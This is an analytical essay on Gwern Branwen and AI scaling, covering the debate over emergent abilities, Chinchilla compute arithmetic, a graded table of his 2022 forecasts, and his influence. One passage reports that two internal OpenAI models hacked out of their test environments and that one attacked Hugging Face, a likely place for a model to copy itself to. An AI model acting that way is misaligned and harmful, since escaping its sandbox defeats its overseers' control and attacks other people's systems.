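The argument peaked on LessWrong in late 2021, after one user plotted progress on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing language models, and found that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern replied that nobody cared about the Penn Treebank. He invented an interview with a forecaster who can extend the trend line indefinitely but can't say at what loss a model will start learning from examples in its prompt, or when it could hack its way onto the internet. In the end, the forecaster can only offer "Lines go straight?" Gwern asked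 who had predicted in 2018 what a model of GPT-3's size would be able to do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects the most dangerous advances in AI to come abruptly, took up Gwern's questions. His opponent was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had left OpenAI that January and who expects more gradual progress. Christiano answered that Gwern's spikes "seem to be basically measurement artifacts", and offered to say whether a particular measurement was likely to produce them if someone named one. He was happy to predict benchmark scores or how much people would pay for AI, and he complained that the other side wouldn't commit to any numbers. The user with the Penn Treebank chart thought it suspicious that whatever was said to jump was always hard to measure. He pointed to a Google chatbot whose ratings from human judges had improved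 almost in a straight line as its predictions got better.

A measurement could create a jump. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and a model gets credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right half the time, and the errors are independent, it scores 0.5⁵, or 3%. At 70% per token the score is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though per-token accuracy improves steadily.

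Gwern's January 2022 page linked a subreddit thread that collected cases of jumps. He later added papers on the same subject to the page, including *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, which connects the two sides of the dispute. Institutions invest in large models because scaling laws make the gains predictable, but the harmful behaviour that comes with those gains is difficult to predict, so institutions can end up funding systems whose risks nobody has forecast.

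Another was *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jason Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, for instance, GPT-3 scored no better than chance, but a Google model with 540 billion parameters scored above chance. Wei's team knew about the scoring problem, but noted that jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a model to get a long answer exactly right.

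Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made Christiano's case in detail in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They took arithmetic problems on which GPT-3 models appeared to improve suddenly, and when they gave partial credit according to how many tokens were wrong, the improvement became gradual. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving full marks or none on a multiple-choice question. They also produced artificial jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

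Christiano was therefore right about many of the best-known cases. Gwern's rule that a failed prompt proves little supports this, since a small model that scores zero may already have part of the skill. But a score that gives no partial credit is sometimes the one that matters, since a program with one wrong character may not run. And finding a smoother measure afterward doesn't answer his question about who had predicted the ability.

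*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, suggests that some of the jumps remain when the scoring changes. It compared models of different sizes at the same loss. On several tests, including school-level mathematics problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold, and then improved, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well, so loss is a better guide to ability than Gwern had allowed. But the researchers found the thresholds by testing models that had already crossed them.

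## The 2022 forecasts and the evidence of influence, up to 2026

In May 2022, Gwern posted an essay on r/MLScaling about the two years since the GPT-3 paper and what he expected from the next two. The copy on his site, Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, includes second thoughts that he added later in bracketed notes, some dated 2025. It also links to an outside evaluation from October 2024.

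He called the essay hasty. Its main point was that the curves had not bent. He had spent a few days tagging his old notes on papers and was struck by how dated the papers looked, with researchers boasting of networks 20 layers deep or treating a million sentences as a huge dataset. He had once followed the automated search for better network designs, hoping that compute could replace expert judgement. Now he thought all that work had wasted compute that would have been better used on a bigger standard model. The papers he found most painful had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but lacked the data and compute to make it work.

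### Chinchilla and the size of models

One of his forecasts relied on the Chinchilla paper, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had published only two months earlier, in March 2022, and which is named after the model they built to test their conclusions. They trained more than 400 models to learn how to split a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text, and found that size and data should grow in proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times larger and give it about 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended five times the size and only twice the text.

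The best mix came to about 20 training tokens per parameter. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the compute for a model with N parameters is

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

and the best size for a given budget is the square root of C/120. PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, or 1.4 tokens per parameter. Its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. By the formula, Google should have spent them on a model of about 145 billion parameters and given it 2.9 trillion tokens.

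In its own, simpler test, DeepMind compared two of its models that took about the same amount of compute to train. The earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60%.

Gwern concluded that dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, would not grow beyond PaLM's 540 billion parameters, and that developers would train on more text instead. Chinchilla alone doesn't justify this conclusion, because the best model size still grows with compute. A model of PaLM's size becomes the best choice at about 14 times PaLM's compute. Meta used slightly more than that to train Llama 3.1 in 2024, yet stopped at 405 billion parameters.

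The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a training budget but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Every parameter in a dense model adds to the compute needed for every answer, so a developer with many users does better to train a smaller model for longer. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models avoid much of this added compute.

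Total parameter counts therefore kept rising. Nesov estimated in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, his running series of LessWrong posts, that the largest models of September 2026 have 10 to 20 trillion total parameters, and that the practical limit had risen tenfold in a year. The heading of Gwern's forecast, "Parameter scaling halts", is wrong as written, but the text below it about dense models has held up, at least among models whose size is public.

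### The forecasts and what became of them

| Forecast, May 2022 | Gwern's later note | May 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of bad publicity will stop the big companies from giving the public direct access to their models | "The most important wrong prediction" | Wrong. Google and Microsoft ran public chatbots, and Meta gave away Llama 3 | Wrong. Anyone can use leading models, though developers keep some back |
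| PaLM will remain the largest dense transformer | None | Right, among models of known size | Probably right. Nesov's 10–20 trillion is a total count, not a dense one |
| Video generation will fall next, but may take a long time | None | OpenAI had shown its Sora model but not released it | Right. Video generators are in public use |
| Someone will get around to generating music | Suno and Udio did, and got sued | Both companies offered it to the public | Right, but he set no deadline |
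| The largest vision models will resist adversarial inputs | 2025: "not yet proven" | Unproven | Unproven as of his 2025 note |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | None | Doubtful. Waymo sold driverless rides in a few US cities | Wrong on most readings. Waymo serves more cities |
| Automated theorem proving may be near a sudden leap | The big surprise was ChatGPT | An AI system solved most of a set of olympiad geometry problems | Right. AI proves new theorems, including long-open problems |
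| China is "overrated probably" | None | Chinese labs trailed the best American ones | Chinese labs make the best open-weight models and trail the overall leaders by months |

Gwern had expected the tech giants to keep large models behind the scenes, ranking search results for example, while startups made the striking applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He compares its effect to that of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that panicked the United States into a space race, and says nobody could have predicted that a somewhat better model with a convenient web page would become so popular. That is fair about the timing, but the same essay mentions that Facebook was releasing a large language model publicly, so bad publicity clearly didn't deter every giant even then. He had made a similar mistake in 2020, when he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race.

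The error affected other forecasts. Gwern had high hopes for a successor to Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. He thought "Gato2" should be able to write code, fill in web forms and run robots, and that its owner might sell its labour instead of access to the model. He later wrote that ChatGPT ended the project. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain with DeepMind and told them to build a competitor, which became Gemini. Counting each of these forecasts as a separate mistake would make his record look worse than it was. Similarly, his forecasts about video, music and speech were one bet that scaling works outside text, so they shouldn't count as three successes.

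The first row of the table has become less clear-cut since 2024 because some of the most capable models are not public. *July 2026 News* (Gwern, 2026) links to reports that two internal OpenAI models hacked their way out of their test environments, and that one of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gwern pointed out that there is hardly a better place for a model to copy itself to.

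Gwern wrote in 2022 that video generation was "morally" solved and that only engineering remained. He thought that whoever finished that work probably wouldn't release the trained model, but Stability AI released one in November 2023. In *February 2026 News*, Gwern (2026) wrote that current video models seemed good for little besides spam, deepfake porn and bad video games. He thought their real use was to simulate worlds in which other networks can be trained, and gave the example of a new driving simulator from Waymo, Google's sister company.

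He had anticipated this in his forecast about self-driving cars. He wrote that cars might drive "exquisitely" in simulation but that it wouldn't matter, because a car can't carry the hardware for such large models and because safety requires extreme reliability. He thought a startup starting from scratch might have to solve the problem. But Waymo, one of the oldest companies in the business, was selling driverless rides by the end of the two years his forecast covered. He never defined "major progress", so he could argue that this didn't qualify. In 2026 he still saw little evidence that simulation could provide the last degree of reliability.

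The forecast about adversarial inputs came from theory. An adversarial input is one altered slightly to fool a network, for instance by changing pixels in a photo of a cat until the network classifies it as a toaster. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke had shown that a network needs roughly as many parameters as data points to fit its data. To fit it smoothly, so that a small change in the input can't change the output much, the network needs that number multiplied by the dimension of the data, which is large for images. Gwern took this to mean that researchers could stop inventing defences and wait for bigger models. He wrote in a 2025 note that the line of research had been abandoned, partly because the field turned to small models. The confirmation he had forecast therefore didn't come, though nobody refuted the idea.

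Several forecasts are too vague to grade. Gwern wrote that Gato2 "may or may not" generalise remarkably, which no result could contradict, and that there would probably be at least one big surprise, which is almost as hard to disprove. He wrote "overrated probably" without specifying whose rating he meant. His music forecast would have come true in any year. He introduced his mathematics forecast with "perhaps", but he named the ingredients: language models that can code, step-by-step reasoning, search and more compute. In January 2024 DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a program that makes logical deductions, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. The mathematics forecast turned out much better than his unhedged one about self-driving cars.

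He based his low opinion of China on unimpressive samples from its models and on Xi Jinping's treatment of the technology industry. He also suspected, and later stated, that much Chinese work on mixtures of experts was worthless. Yet he says in the same notes that the winning designs use many small experts alongside a shared dense core. The Chinese company DeepSeek published such a design in January 2024 and used it in a large model that May. He may be right about the earlier papers, but his judgement of them was a poor guide to what Chinese labs would do next.

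He was too gloomy about funding as well. In 2022 he thought venture capital was shutting down for a while and congratulated Anthropic on raising its funds in time. His February 2026 page links to Anthropic's announcement that it had raised another $30 billion.

Gwern would not have expected a high score. He ended the essay by saying that most of what people imagine does happen over 10 to 20 years, but most of it doesn't happen over two, "and not for any good reasons". People leave for startups, lawyers hold up a release, or a project stops when it is 90% done.

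### Who was influenced?

In their 2024 interview, published as *Gwern*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced Branwen as someone who had "deeply influenced the people building AGI". Patel had interviewed many people in the field and may have heard this from them. But he named none of them in the introduction, and hosts have an incentive to make their guests sound important.

The dates also limit how much influence Branwen could have had. He wrote his GPT-3 essay in response to the model, months after OpenAI's researchers had published their scaling law. In the interview, he lists others who saw scaling coming, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, and Shane Legg at DeepMind. These men were building the systems he was writing about. He could have encouraged them, or helped persuade people who later joined them, but he didn't give them the idea. He said he wanted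 "my small part of the story" on the record.

Branwen reports that the interview brought him a six-figure sum in donations over the next few years and many offers of short-term housing, which sped up his move to the San Francisco Bay Area. From May 2025 he spent much more time there. These responses show that he has devoted readers, some of them with money, but not that any of them built something differently because of him.

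EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out in July 2020 to make a public copy of GPT-3, looks like a promising case of Gwern's influence. According to EleutherAI's *Year One*, the machine learning world was unimpressed by GPT-3, except for a few "indomitable nerds" who held out against the "scaling-deniers". Gwern had made a very similar complaint a few weeks earlier. The group formed on the chat server of Shawn Presser, a programmer who had worked with Gwern on training GPT-2 to write music. However, *Year One* begins its account of the founding with Connor Leahy, a member who saw a paper that almost made training even larger models seem possible, and who still had access to plenty of Google's AI chips from his earlier work on GPT-2. Gwern's arguments were probably familiar to people on that server. If they helped, they more likely reached the group through conversation than through a monthly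 email.

His effect on other writers is much easier to trace. Scott Alexander named Gwern's comments as a source when he wrote about GPT-3 in June 2020, and Eliezer Yudkowsky took up his questions in the 2021 argument about sudden gains. Both cases involve his essays and comments. The clearest sign of the subreddit's influence is the October 2024 evaluation, which checked a two-year-old Reddit post line by line.

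Even a large effect from a list of links is hard to detect. A researcher who finds a useful paper through r/MLScaling will cite the paper and has no reason to mention the subreddit. The newsletter and the subreddit may have saved many people time, or helped them reach a result sooner, without leaving any record. The lack of records also makes it easy to overestimate their influence.

### A reader who expected AGI by 2023

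Gwern's influence also contributed to a mistaken forecast. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023*, a 2023 blog post, looks back at its author's 2020 Facebook forecast that AGI was one to three years away. The author had relied on Gwern's rule that a prompt can show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. At the time the rule seemed to be confirmed constantly, as people kept finding prompts that made GPT-3 do things others had said it couldn't. The author also reasoned that, since predicting text includes predicting academic research and reasoning, a model that beat humans at prediction might be generally intelligent.

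By 2023 the author thought ChatGPT had "proved Gwern wrong". GPT-3 could already do most of what ChatGPT did, but only for people who were good at prompting. For everyone else, those abilities might as well not have existed. This is a good point about products, but it doesn't contradict the rule, which is about what a model can do, not what the public notices. The author's other explanations are more fundamental. Language models made things up and were too unreliable to take over jobs, even when they could do 80 or 90% of the work. The author had also expected big improvements in network design, which hadn't come, and had underestimated robotics.

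The rule was a bad basis for predicting when AGI would arrive. If failures never count against a model, the evidence can't show how much it still lacks, and AGI can always seem to need only a better prompt. Gwern didn't use the rule to set a date. His rough calculation in 2020 pointed to 2027, and he called even that irresponsible. In the 2024 interview, he said that until about 2010 he had expected AGI well after 2050, and that his estimate had moved about two years earlier every year since the image classifiers of the early 2010s. He used 2028, which he described as Anthropic's timeline, as a starting point for his own plans.

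The blogger still believed that predicting the next word would be enough and that only the timing was wrong. He or she multiplied the original estimate by six, a factor taken from a joke about software engineers, and got a new window of 2026 to 2038.

### The two channels in 2026

The monthly pages continued on Gwern's site until at least July 2026, though it is unclear whether he emails them to anyone. They have become sparse. The July page still has the "links on TODO" placeholder, the headings for genetics, economics and philosophy are empty, AI has three entries, and "Matters of Scale" is gone. His own work that month was eight comics and a script that turns any web page into marbled paper. He wrote more about a Terry Pratchett novel than about AI. After reading so much machine-written text, he could barely stand Pratchett's jokes, which reminded him of Claude trying to be witty.

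The pages still record major events. *April 2026 News* (Gwern, 2026) linked to Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But a reader could no longer reconstruct a month of scaling research from these pages, as one could from the 2020 and 2021 issues.

Gwern's *Changelog* still mentioned regular subreddit submissions in late 2025. In February 2026, he announced that he was moving his link sharing from Reddit to Substack Notes, a short-post feed run by the company that used to send his emails. He didn't say how this would affect r/MLScaling, and in August *The Scaling Hypothesis* still included a recommendation to follow the subreddit for more research.

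The fullest record is now Gwern's *'AI scaling' directory*, a page separate from both the newsletter and the subreddit. It lists hundreds of papers, articles and posts, with entries up to June 2026. Recent ones include an attempt to measure how long a problem models can solve without writing out their reasoning, and a language model built to resemble one from 1930. The directory also lists "30 Questions for Hans Moravec", a 2026 piece with Gwern as first author. Moravec is one of the two futurists whose faith in computing power had struck Gwern as magical thinking twenty years earlier.

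Over the same period, "scaling" came to mean more than it did when he opened the subreddit. Developers now also scale up the quality of their data, the amount of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and the time a model spends working before it replies. The well-established scaling laws only relate a model's size and data to its loss on one fixed kind of text, and no public law for reinforcement learning is as widely accepted. A model that gets better at predicting web text will mostly get better at predicting forum posts and celebrity gossip, because the web contains so little advanced mathematics. Developers have therefore moved away from training on raw web text by the Chinchilla recipe, and now choose or create data closer to the work they want done. This is a large part of why some small models now outperform much larger ones from a few years ago.

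Simply making a network bigger usually fails, too. The data has to be rich enough for a larger model to keep improving, the signals that adjust the parameters have to reach every layer intact, and training has to stay stable. Small bugs can also do more harm in larger models. If a coding error leaks a trace of the next token, a small network may never learn to exploit it, while a large one does and becomes useless. Many people who tried larger networks before these problems were solved would have seen little or no improvement, and they were reporting their results correctly. Gwern tends instead to attribute the field's slowness to a lack of computing power and to researchers' faith in clever algorithms.
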